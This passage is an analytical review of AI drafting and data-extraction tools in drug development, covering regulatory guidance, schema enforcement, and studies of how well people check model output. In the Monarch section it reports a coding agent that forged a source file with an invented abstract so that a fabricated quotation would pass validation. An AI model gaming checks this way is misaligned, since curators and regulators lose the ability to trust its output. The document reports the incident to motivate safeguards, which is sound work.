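A reviewed first draft also needs more work before a company can submit it. Baser cites the software vendor Certara, which estimates that writing a clinical study report takes about 120 hours over four weeks, and that the whole period from final trial data to approved report takes 83 days. Even if the writing took no time, about 55 days would remain. Clinical Leader's *Beyond Faster Drafts*, which summarizes a white paper by the research contractor PPD, similarly argues that adding AI to an unchanged process leaves the old delays in review and hand-offs. PPD has services to sell, but Certara's figures support it on this point.

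Research on doctors' notes gives some reason for optimism. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted the time doctors spent reviewing and editing notes drafted by AI, and 16 of them found a clear saving. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that studies with small savings may have gone unpublished. Doctors also have a much easier task, because they have just held the consultation that the note describes, while a toxicologist may be checking a summary of a study that someone else ran six years ago.

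A fairer test of AutoIND would not be hard to design. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, ten medical writers each wrote six short summaries, some from scratch and others from an AI first draft. Takeda could do the same with sections of an IND, measure the time until a second expert was willing to sign the text, and count the errors left in both versions.

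### What regulators ask of the reviewer

In January 2025 the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposed a seven-step process for assessing AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The company then plans how to show that the model is credible in that role, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

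It is unclear whether a tool like AutoIND falls within the scope of this draft guidance. The guidance excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as writing a regulatory submission, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Baser describes operational uses as excluded without mentioning this condition. A model that corrects grammar surely meets it, but one that decides which findings go into a toxicology summary may not, because a reader who relies on the summary could miss a hazard. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

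If the guidance does apply, the expert's review should affect the risk rating. A model has less influence on the first human dose if the toxicologist works from the original reports instead of taking the NOAEL from the draft. It is unclear how far a company may lower the rating because of expert review, and Baser notes that the industry association PhRMA has asked the FDA to clarify this. Burugupalli and colleagues would not count the review at all in the initial rating.

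The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, almost a year and a half after the comment period closed, and it is not binding. Its future became harder to predict when the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer left, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in July in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The acting commissioner has said that AI remains a priority. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre has added AI to the list of guidance it plans to issue this year. The FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, so a search for the guidance on its website may also need that term.

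The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been more direct about text. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) asks for "close human supervision" when companies use AI to draft, edit or translate product information, the official texts for doctors and patients. The EMA warns that language models tend to produce plausible output that is wrong or incomplete, and it expects a quality review to make sure that all generated text is factually and syntactically correct before submission. An IND summary is a different kind of document, but the same reasoning applies. However, the review may not catch missing content, because it only has to establish that the text is correct. AutoIND's toxicology summaries scored above 89% on correctness even though much of the necessary content was missing.

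In January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage from animal studies to manufacturing. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that they are not formal guidance for industry but indicate what such guidance may contain. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) describes each in a sentence or two. Under these principles, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, and companies should document where data came from and how they processed it, in enough detail for someone else to verify.

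The eighth principle, which covers assessment of the complete system, "including human-AI interactions", is the most demanding for a company with a drafting tool. For AutoIND, meeting it would mean testing the draft and its reviewer together. Eser and colleagues used the reviewer to assess the draft, so their study cannot show how many errors the reviewer missed, or how many would remain in the text that Takeda finally sent to the FDA.

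The principles do not specify what to measure. Baser proposes a more concrete reporting standard for health-economic evidence. Companies would report what fraction of the AI's output people reviewed, who the reviewers were, what qualified them, and how often they disagreed with the AI. Drug developers could report the same information for an IND, and most of it would be easy to collect.

### Does the law require an expert?

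In their paper on TSAssistant, Zheng and colleagues go further than the regulators do. They write that regulatory guidance "explicitly requires expert accountability for safety decisions", and that this makes full automation inappropriate however well it performs. They cite a 2014 article by Cook and colleagues, which is AstraZeneca's analysis of why its own drug projects succeeded or failed, not a regulatory document. It was published years before language models could draft a safety report. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues describe it as the source of AstraZeneca's 5R framework, a set of company guidelines for choosing projects.

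Part of the claim is better supported, because people do have to answer for the safety decision in an IND. The FDA requires every IND to give the names and qualifications of the people who evaluated the results of each animal or laboratory study and concluded that the proposed trial is reasonably safe to begin. A company could not list AutoIND as one of them. In Europe, the reflection paper makes the company responsible for ensuring that its models and data pipelines are fit for purpose.

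This rule does not cover most of TSAssistant's output, though, because target safety assessments usually come long before an IND. The FDA's draft guidance also excludes drug discovery. The EMA considers the regulatory impact of AI in discovery low as long as poor performance harms only the developer. Stricter principles apply if the results later become part of the evidence submitted to a regulator. Roche has good scientific reasons to keep experts in charge of these assessments, but it could not cite the IND rule as the reason.

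Both the draft guidance and the joint principles tie the amount of oversight to the risk of the particular use, so a company with strong evidence that a low-risk tool performs well could justify a lighter check.

The IND rule also does not specify how the named experts should reach their conclusion. A toxicologist could be named in the application after reading the full report of every study, or after reading AutoIND's summaries and looking up a few numbers. A toxicologist who relied on the summaries in the AutoIND study would not have seen a dose-formulation analysis for any of the GLP studies.

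## Extraction schemas revised by experts and enforced by programs

Eser and colleagues suggested mandatory fields to keep AutoIND from leaving out study details. A scientist must still decide what each field may contain, and a program must make the model fill it. Two recent biomedical projects divide this work differently. A specialist at the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute revised the schemas after reading the model's mistakes. At the Monarch Initiative, which builds open databases on genes and diseases, programs check each quotation and technical term against its source.

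### How a program enforces a schema

The simplest method is to describe the schema in the prompt. The model usually follows the field names, definitions and allowed values, but nothing prevents it from adding a sentence of explanation or omitting a bracket. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced valid output only 55.7% of the time when relying on the prompt alone.

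A stricter method is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. A program removes the candidates that would break the schema and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a species field allows "rat", "dog" and "monkey", and the model gives "rat" 60%, "dog" 20% and "rodent" 20%. The program removes "rodent", which leaves "rat" with 75% and "dog" with 25%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, constrained decoding raised the share of valid output to 92.2%. Output can still be invalid if, for example, the model reaches its length limit before it closes the last bracket.

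A validator then checks the finished output. It can apply rules that are hard to enforce token by token, such as one that compares the dose in a record with the study's list of dose groups. If the output fails, the pipeline can return the error to the model for another try, leave the field empty, or send the record to a person. The error message should list every fault, because one output can have several. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models with schemas described only in the prompt and found that an output could have both stray formatting around it and a text that was too long. A program that removed the formatting and counted the output as repaired would miss the overlong text.

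Here is a short schema for one toxicology finding, with an output for the invented compound from the liver example:

| Field | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Rat, mouse, dog, monkey or "not stated" | Rat |
| Dose | One of the study's dose levels, or "not stated" | 15 |
| Unit | mg/kg/day, mg/m³ or "not stated" | mg/kg/day |
| Route | Oral gavage, diet, intravenous, inhalation or "not stated" | Oral gavage |
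| Finding | A term from the company's list of tissue findings | Hepatocellular necrosis |
| Supporting quotation | A sentence that appears word for word in the report | "Hepatocellular necrosis was present in four of ten males." |

The output passes every check, and the quotation is genuine, but it comes from a paragraph about the 50 mg/kg group. The rats on 15 mg/kg had healthy livers. A toxicologist who trusted this record would lower the NOAEL from 15 to 5 mg/kg, and the highest starting dose for a 60 kg volunteer would fall from about 15 mg to about 5 mg. A validator that required the dose to appear in the quotation would catch this error, but it would also reject many correct records, because reports often give the dose in a heading or at the top of a table column.

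Models often produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling schemas from passages of text and questions. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time but scored only 82.5% on value accuracy. Across all the models, between 17% and 31% of the values were wrong. In a separate test on meeting transcripts, one model gave a product's target age group as 25 to 35 instead of 15 to 35.

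These error rates probably overstate how often models make mistakes in normal use. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong if the reference answer was "American", and the models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. A more recent test, *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), also flagged errors in schema-valid output, especially in extraction tasks, though no person had yet confirmed them. It recommends that companies report validity and correctness separately.

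### How a specialist revised the Ottawa schemas

Mortezaagha, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *From chaos to clarity*, built a pipeline to extract data from 734 papers about measuring patients' blood levels of direct oral anticoagulants, a group of drugs that prevent clots. They used Mistral OCR 3, a model from December 2025 that reads pages as images and fills in schemas directly. The pipeline splits each paper into chunks of up to eight pages and runs five schemas on every chunk. The schemas cover study design, patients, laboratory methods, clinical outcomes, and how well other clotting tests can stand in for a direct measurement.

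Shaw, the team's specialist in these measurements, led the work on the schemas. Many fields have a controlled vocabulary, a closed list of allowed terms; the drug field, for example, accepts only five names. The definitions also contain rules for difficult cases. The model must not record a study of a test's diagnostic accuracy as an ordinary cohort study, and a formal definition in the methods section takes precedence over a passing mention in the discussion. If the paper is unclear, the model should leave the field empty.

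A vocabulary can also hide differences between tests. When the pipeline summarizes its results, it converts "anti-Xa assay" and "chromogenic anti-FXa" to "Calibrated anti-Xa assay", which makes papers easier to compare. But if a paper mentions only an "anti-Xa assay", the assay may have been calibrated for heparin, and one of the five schemas lists that as a different test. Only someone who knows the laboratory methods would notice the problem.

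For each major classification, the model also has to copy the sentence that supports it. It did so in more than 99% of cases where the source paper contained the information in readable text. The provenance field was therefore rarely empty in these cases, but the paper describing the pipeline does not mention any program that checks whether the copied sentences are genuine.

Reviewers scored 13 kinds of information before and after the team revised the schemas and prompts:

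| Information | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definitions and length of follow-up | 33% | 95% |
| Whether the study measured clinical outcomes, and which | 50% | 100% |
| Patient subgroups | 63% | 95% |
| Reason for measuring the drug level | 70% | 90% |
| Conventional clotting tests | 70% | 90% |
| Time between dose and blood sample | 70% | 90% |
| Test used to measure the drug level | 70% | 95% |
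| Global clotting tests, which follow the whole clotting process | 70% | 100% |
| Study design | 75% | 100% |
| Use of drug-level thresholds in treatment | 75% | 100% |
| Handling of samples before the test | 80% | 95% |
| Reason for prescribing the anticoagulant | 90% | 95% |
| Numeric drug-level thresholds | 100% | 100% |

The pipeline behind the "before" column also enforced schemas, but it still got two-thirds of the outcome definitions wrong. Results improved after Shaw's review of the errors led to more precise definitions. The team added an explicit "none" for studies that measured no clinical outcomes, tightened the keyword lists, and wrote rules to separate what a study examined from what it only mentioned as background. For example, almost any paper on anticoagulants mentions bleeding in its introduction, even if the study didn't count bleeds.

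The direction of these results is convincing, but their size is uncertain. Two reviewers scored the records together, without blinding or a reference set of correct answers. They worked from a reconstruction of each paper that the same model had produced, so a misread digit could appear in both the record and the text beside it. The specialist had used a random sample of 50 papers to find the errors, and it is unclear from the paper whether the "after" scores come from new papers. Bayer's team, by contrast, tested its final prompts on 39 studies it had not used before.

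The scoring also excluded information that a paper did not report. If the model invented a follow-up period for a study that gave none, the reviewers may not have counted it as an error. The scores therefore give little idea of specificity, which the rules on leaving fields empty were meant to improve.

The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample of 50 papers, since 95% of 50 is 47.5. The exclusions may explain this, and most of the scores would fit a sample of about 20 papers. But the published confidence intervals are based on 50. The interval for a score of 95% is 86.5% to 98.9%, whereas 19 correct answers out of 20 would give about 76% to 99%.

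Mortezaagha and colleagues also report strong internal consistency, because chunks of the same paper rarely gave conflicting values. When they did, the pipeline flagged the record for a person to check. This is a useful safeguard, but as with TSAssistant's repeated runs, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Most papers also had no second chunk to compare. The pipeline made only 978 chunks from 734 papers, so at least about two-thirds of the papers must have fitted into one chunk, apart from the figure and table captions, which it processed separately.

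Other figures in the paper have the same weakness. For the 97.9% "completeness" on outcomes, a paper counts as complete if at least one field in the group has a value. The 98.6% score for text recognition comes partly from plausibility checks, such as whether percentages are 100 or less, so a wrong but plausible number would not lower it.

The study supports revising a schema with an expert, but it did not compare the pipeline with one that had no schema, so it does not show how much better a schema is than plain instructions. The remaining errors mostly involved complicated tables, information split between chunks, and terms that the vocabularies did not cover. The team estimates that schemas for a new subject would take an engineer and an expert two to four weeks.

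### Checking quotations and terms at Monarch

The Monarch Initiative's draft paper *Agentic Biomedical Curation* describes DisMech, a database of how more than 1,600 disorders develop. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex do much of the writing. According to the draft, the agents produce entries faster than curators can check them, and their mistakes look convincing. An invented reference number has the right number of digits, and an invented quotation matches the style of the paper cited. Curators who scan such entries will miss most of these errors and approve work they have not checked. The draft therefore proposes that people write the rules and that programs enforce them, an approach it calls "human-regulating-the-loop".

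Each change to the database goes through three checks, none of which uses a language model:

- The first checks the format, including required fields and allowed values.
- The second checks terms against ontologies, standard vocabularies in which every term has an identifier and an official label. HP:0001324, for example, means "Muscle weakness". If an agent labels it "Hypotonia", which means low muscle tone, the program rejects the entry. A curator would be unlikely to know the number by heart.
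- The third checks that each quotation appears, character for character, in a stored copy of the source. This catches invented and paraphrased quotations, as well as most sentences taken from the wrong paper. It also rejects some genuine quotations because of differences in spacing or character encoding.

A retry can defeat the third check. In one incident, an agent supported a claim about a disease with a quotation that was not in the stored source, and the program rejected it. The agent had instructions to "resolve the validation failure", so it wrote a source file itself, with an invented abstract that contained the quotation. The entry then passed all three checks.

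The project now forbids agents to edit the stored sources and checks the files for signs of forgery. A well-made forgery could still pass, because no program yet compares the stored text with the original. The draft proposes downloading the sources again to make that comparison and, where possible, blocking agents from writing to the source folder. A drug company could block write access from the start, since an agent that extracts findings doesn't need to change the study reports.

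Scanned reports would need text recognition, which Mortezaagha and colleagues warn can misread digits in ways that pass validation. If the software turns 15 mg/kg into 16 mg/kg, a quotation with the wrong dose will match the stored text exactly, so the validator will accept it. Reviewers would need to see the page image to catch the error.

The draft reports from experience that the format check catches the most errors and the quotation check catches the most dangerous ones, but it gives no counts or measured error rates. Its claim that curators approve work they could not verify still has a placeholder for a reference. The claim is plausible, but the draft does not show that curators miss most invented quotations or that the programs catch them.

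A planned evaluation would test both. The team wants to plant known errors in correct entries, such as a paraphrased quotation or a genuine but irrelevant one, and compare which errors the programs, an AI reviewer and blinded experts catch and how long each review takes. The results would matter for the project's rules, which already let some routine changes enter the database without a person's approval once they pass the checks.

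### Do format restrictions make models less accurate?

Requiring a model to fill in a schema may make it worse at reading the evidence. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a fixed format. dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute and adds new experiments. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the effect depends on the model, the size of the schema and the difficulty of the task.

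Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On maths, science and logic problems, the request alone lowered the scores of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered them by a further 1.6. The request barely lowered the scores of three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing JSON, the most common format for structured data, was also harmless for these models, but enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points.

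*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that even recent commercial models can lose accuracy on hard problems when they answer in JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on difficult maths with and without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. On competition maths, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

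The two results for Haiku 4.5 probably differ because the studies used different schemas. Lee and colleagues asked for only the reasoning and the answer, whereas Fan also required fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan found that larger schemas did more harm.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that enforcement itself should not reduce accuracy. At each step, let Z be the total probability of the tokens that the schema allows. The probability of the correct answer then becomes

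P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, free) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Z cannot exceed 1, so if the schema allows the correct answer, the probability of that answer rises or stays the same. In the species example, Z is 0.8, and the probability of "rat" rises from 60% to 60% ÷ 0.8 = 75%. If a report gives no dose and the field accepts only numbers, the schema excludes the correct answer, and its probability drops to zero.

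Their experiments on eleven small and mid-sized open models were consistent with this. With the same prompt and format, accuracy was generally as good or better with enforcement. Limits on the values helped more than limits on the format, by up to 17.4%. However, the 17.4% figure comes from a simple puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names, and the schema fixed the number of letters in the answer. Few toxicology fields can be restricted that tightly.

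*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reported a less favourable result. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 for the older Llama-3.1-8B. One possible explanation is that the mathematical argument takes the model's reasoning as given, while a format enforced from the first token can cut that reasoning short. The guide sensibly advises developers to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the model they plan to use.

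Most of these tests involve puzzles and exam questions, and Lee and colleagues expect simple extraction to suffer less. Singh and colleagues found little effect when they enforced schemas for three models on meeting transcripts. The accuracy of the values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Large schemas are riskier. The February *ExtractBench* tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on long PDF documents. When the model providers' own software enforced the schemas, the share of valid output fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the 31-field résumé schema as too complex. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, mostly because it had seldom produced valid output without enforcement. No model could fill a 369-field schema, with or without enforcement.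 Newer models may do better, but splitting a large schema into parts, as the Ottawa team did, is an easy precaution.

Another precaution is to let the model reason or write freely first and fill in the schema afterwards. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. In DiscoVerse, agents already write up their findings before another agent fills in Roche's schemas. The second step should still have access to the source passages, or it will copy any mistake in the draft. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also found that changing the prompting method can shift errors from the format to the values, so a developer who checks only whether the output is valid might mistake this shift for progress.

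### Which errors need a scientist

A validator can exclude an error only if someone can write an exact rule for it and the program has a reliable source to check against. This divides the common extraction errors as follows:

| Error | What a program can do | What a scientist must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field or forbidden value | Exclude it | Whether the fields and allowed values suit the question |
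| Invented identifier or mismatched label | Exclude it, with an up-to-date vocabulary | Whether the term describes this finding |
| Invented quotation | Exclude it, if agents cannot change the source | Whether the sentence supports the claim |
| Value from the wrong dose group or study | Catch some cases by comparing fields | Which animals the passage describes |
| Missing study | Flag it, if the company has a complete list of studies | Whether the missing study could change the answer |
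| Missing finding within a study | Flag it, if the findings are also available as data | Whether the finding matters |
| Harmless change recorded as harmful | Check that the quoted conclusion is in the report | Whether the evidence supports that conclusion |

The false record for the 15 mg/kg group belongs in the fourth row. Requiring a second quotation, from the heading or table column that gives the dose, would make the mistake easier to see. A program could confirm that both quotations are in the report, but a toxicologist would still have to check that they describe the same animals.

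The last row depends most on scientific judgement. A schema can include a field for the study pathologist's conclusion on whether a change was harmful, with a supporting quotation. If the pathologist did not reach a conclusion, the model should leave the field empty for a toxicologist to fill in.

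## Human checking of data extracted from clinical trials

Drug companies have published little about how well people catch a model's extraction errors, but researchers who write systematic reviews have studied this more closely. For a systematic review, researchers gather all the trials on a medical question and record data from each trial report, such as the number of patients in each group and how many had a heart attack. Many then pool the numbers in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across trials. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes a system for checking such data, points out that a single wrong sample size can change the pooled result and the medical advice based on it. According to *GUEST* (2026), a set of draft guidelines for using AI in reviews, extraction errors are harder to detect later than mistakes in choosing the trials.

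### How often people make mistakes

Review teams therefore assign two people to each trial. Sometimes one person extracts the data and the other verifies it against the report. In double extraction, two people fill in the same form independently, compare their answers and resolve the differences. Some teams add a third person. For *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a 2026 orthopaedics study, two medical students extracted the data separately and agreed on one version, which a surgery resident then verified.

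Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk for the review network Cochrane, collected error rates from earlier research:

| Who extracts the data | Errors |
|---|---|
| One person | 34–36% |
| One person, with a second person verifying | 16–24% |
| Two people independently | 14–16% |

A verifier seems to remove between a third and a half of the errors, and double extraction removes slightly more. Cochrane's standards make double extraction mandatory for outcome data and highly desirable for study characteristics. The ranges come from four publications between 2006 and 2024, which may not have counted errors in the same way. They are therefore only a rough benchmark for the newer studies, but they do show that a human-made table is a poor reference standard.

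### Claude inside six live reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data in six systematic reviews already under way. For 63 studies, people extracted the data in the traditional way, while in a parallel group Claude extracted it first and a person verified the result. Adjudicators who did not know which group had produced which data then compared 9,341 items. The team used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded.

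The error types and times below come from Gartlehner's talk:

| Result | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

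The two groups made about equally many major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrected them. The two-point difference in accuracy looks firmer because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but their width suggests that they were calculated as if all 9,341 items were independent. One review supplied 3,265 of the items from only seven studies, so misreading the layout of one of those papers could make dozens of items wrong at once. The safer conclusion is that the two methods were about equally accurate. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy, while the published version says only that it may offer "a viable, more efficient alternative".

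The time saving is larger, though time was hard to track consistently and Claude did not save time in every review. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the median time rose from 60 minutes without Claude to 85 minutes with it.

The adjudicators opened the journal article only when the two extractions differed, which happened for 22.8% of the items. If both groups had recorded the same wrong number, it would have counted as correct for both, so each method's true accuracy may be somewhat lower than the table shows.

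The published abstract reports precision of 99.2% with Claude and 98.9% without, whereas the preprint reports 98.9% with Claude. The error counts match the preprint, but only if fabricated values are the sole false positives. A number copied from the wrong group then lowers recall rather than precision, the reverse of how Roche's experts scored DiscoVerse. When misplaced and miscalculated values are also counted, the share of filled fields that were wrong in the Claude group was closer to one in 20, whereas a reader may expect one in 100 from "99% precision".

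### Did the checkers correct the model?

These figures describe the data after the human check. Gartlehner and colleagues' abstract does not report how many errors Claude made before the check, so the share the verifiers caught is unknown. The check would have removed a quarter of Claude's errors if 12% of its answers had been wrong, and 70% of them if 30% had been wrong.

About 230 major errors and 75 fabricated values remained in the Claude group after someone had verified the data. Fabricated values were the only type of error that was more common with Claude than without it, even though they should be the easiest to reject. Automation bias may partly explain this.

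An earlier test of Claude alone, which Gartlehner's talk summarizes, cannot fill the gap. Claude got 154 of 160 items right in ten open-access trial reports, better than the human-checked result in the live reviews, presumably because the papers or the questions were easier.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes LEADS, a small model based on Mistral-7B and trained to search for, screen and extract data from medical studies. Two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial publications, seeing LEADS's answers for half of the tasks. They were right 85% of the time and took 83 seconds per task with LEADS, compared with 80% and 114 seconds without it.

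In a separate manual check, LEADS alone scored 66.2% on study characteristics and 56.7% on trial results. Unless the two researchers had much easier papers, they must have corrected many of its mistakes. They told the team that its answers were often imperfect but helped them find the right place in the paper. Still, 15% of the final answers were wrong, and two people are too few to show what other checkers would do.

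*ReviewPilot* (October 2026) studied a review system running on gpt-6-luna. People who checked the extracted values against the sources restored missing participant counts and removed labels that the papers did not support. The study presents these checks as qualitative error analysis, so they give examples of what checkers can fix without measuring how often they fix it.

Review teams could easily collect the missing numbers. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines from August, calls for them to record which fields the AI filled and which ones people edited. This record would not show whether the edits were correct, since a checker can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a second expert also judged a random sample of edited and unedited fields, the team could estimate how many errors the first checker caught, missed and introduced.

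Such a sample should include empty fields, because missed data was the most common error in both of Gartlehner's groups. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that three models working alone also often left out key information, though the answers they gave were usually right. Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%.

Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, reports a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching that of experienced human reviewers. The low rate is reassuring, but it covers only invented data, which made up less than a tenth of the errors in the Claude group in Gartlehner's study.

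### Which person does the model replace?

Claude took over the first extraction in the live reviews, and a person checked its work. In July 2025, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues proposed instead, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person compare the two versions. This is closer to double extraction, and it prevents the first person from simply accepting the AI's answer.

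Their evidence concerns only the AI tools. Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1 when compared with data that two people had extracted. Seven values, or 4% of the data, were made up. The proposed arrangement should expose most of these, because a person is unlikely to invent the same value. But it would save less time than having someone check a completed table, since one person still has to read the whole trial report and fill in the form.

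Human work takes up most of the time in these workflows. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, from August 2025, extraction and human review together took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. The model took 26.6 seconds of that, so a faster model would save almost no time. A system that took the checker straight to the right table might save several minutes.

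Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, found a similar time saving in a task closer to drug development. Thirteen clinical trial coordinators extracted information from trial protocols, such as the schedule of visits and the rules for who may take part. With AI assistance, they finished at least 40% faster and found the work less mentally demanding. The tasks were simulations, and the three researchers work for Banting Health AI, which developed the system.

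### TrialMind's test with two people

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains from a much smaller experiment in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*. They tested TrialMind, a pipeline by several of the LEADS researchers that searches for trials, screens them and extracts their data. The tests used Claude 3 Sonnet and a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, both long superseded.

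The user test had two participants. For screening, each picked the ten most relevant studies from each of four sets of 100 candidates. TrialMind had ranked the studies in two of the sets but not in the other two. With the ranking, recall was 71.4% higher and the work took 44.2% less time. The 71.4% is a relative gain, so a rise from 35% to 60% would produce it. Recall rose in two reviews and stayed the same in two others.

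The LEADS team ran a similar screening test with 14 clinicians, who picked ten studies from lists of 30. Recall was 81% with LEADS and 77% without, and clinicians took 22.6% less time with it. LEADS is a different system from TrialMind and the lists were easier, but its more modest results are based on 140 screening tasks, compared with eight for TrialMind.

Each TrialMind participant extracted data from ten studies, five by hand and five by checking and correcting TrialMind's answers. With TrialMind, accuracy was 23.5% higher in relative terms and the work took 63.4% less time. The test included only 20 study extractions, so a few difficult papers could have changed these averages considerably. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of TrialMind's errors the participants corrected or missed.

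The analysis of TrialMind's own errors is more useful for deciding what to check. On immunotherapy trials, its general extraction method was right for 95% of items on study design, 74% on the patients and 42% on the results. Accuracy on the results rose to 70% with a specialized procedure in which the model finds the relevant passage, extracts the numbers and writes a short program to do the calculation.

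Only three of the 76 remaining errors in results were hallucinations. Another 36 were inaccurate values, 27 were failures to extract data that the paper contained, and ten concerned data missing from the text supplied. One typical inaccuracy involved a trial of CAR-T, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells. The paper gave the total number of treated patients early on and reported results for those with lung cancer later. A review of lung cancer needs the numbers for that subgroup, but the model may take those for all treated patients.

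Wang and colleagues expect people to spot hallucinations easily because hallucinations have no source reference, but the CAR-T mistake, like DiscoVerse's monkey dose, has a genuine one. For comparison, the team also had people convert GPT-4's plain-text answers into numbers for a meta-analysis. This could not correct the result when GPT-4 had failed to find the relevant passage.

### Four models and one shared mistake

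To reduce the time people spend checking, a company might run several models and send only their disagreements to an expert. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, provide a test of this idea. They gave the same prompt and schema to four models, all since superseded: Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), o4-mini-high (OpenAI) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). The models read descriptions of 67 trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The trials concerned Parkinson's disease and transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a treatment that passes a weak electric current through the scalp. An expert in brain stimulation answered the same questions from the same text.

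| Field | Difficulty | Agreement between models | Mean accuracy against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use brain stimulation? | Simple | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Was the stimulation non-invasive? | Simple | 100% | 96.6% |
| Main type of stimulation | Moderate | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Main target in the brain | Complex | 48.6% with exact wording, 97.0% with synonyms | 95.5% with synonyms |

Agreement on the hardest field was 48.6% when "M1" and "primary motor cortex" counted as different answers, though both name the same brain area. When Young and colleagues counted synonyms as matches, agreement rose to 97.0% across all the trials and 93.9% on the 33 that named a target. A pipeline that compared exact wording would send an expert many pairs of answers that mean the same thing.

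Numbers varied more between models. Session length could be compared in only 19 trials, where o4-mini-high and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the expert exactly and Llama 4 Maverick was off by an average of 2.4 minutes.

The most important error was in a field with perfect agreement among the models. One trial combined tDCS and focused ultrasound, which are non-invasive, with deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant electrodes in the brain. All four models classified the trial as non-invasive, although each quoted the sentence that mentioned deep brain stimulation. The expert classified it correctly.

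This was the only invasive trial in the set, so the models identified no invasive trials but still averaged 96.6% on the question. A program that always answered "non-invasive" would have scored 98.5% (66 out of 67), beating the models' average because they sometimes gave no answer, which counted as an error. Young and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for invasive and non-invasive trials. F1 is about 0.98 for the non-invasive trials and 0 for the invasive one, so macro-F1 is 0.49.

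Agreement cannot reveal such an error because it compares the models with one another, not with the document. Suppose four models each misread 5% of fields for unrelated reasons. The chance that all four misread the same field is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. In that case, agreement would be excellent evidence. But suppose that 1% of fields contain wording that misleads every model. In 1,000 fields, ten would then be wrong with full agreement, and a pipeline that sends only disagreements to an expert would never send those ten. Adding a fifth model that falls for the same wording would not help.

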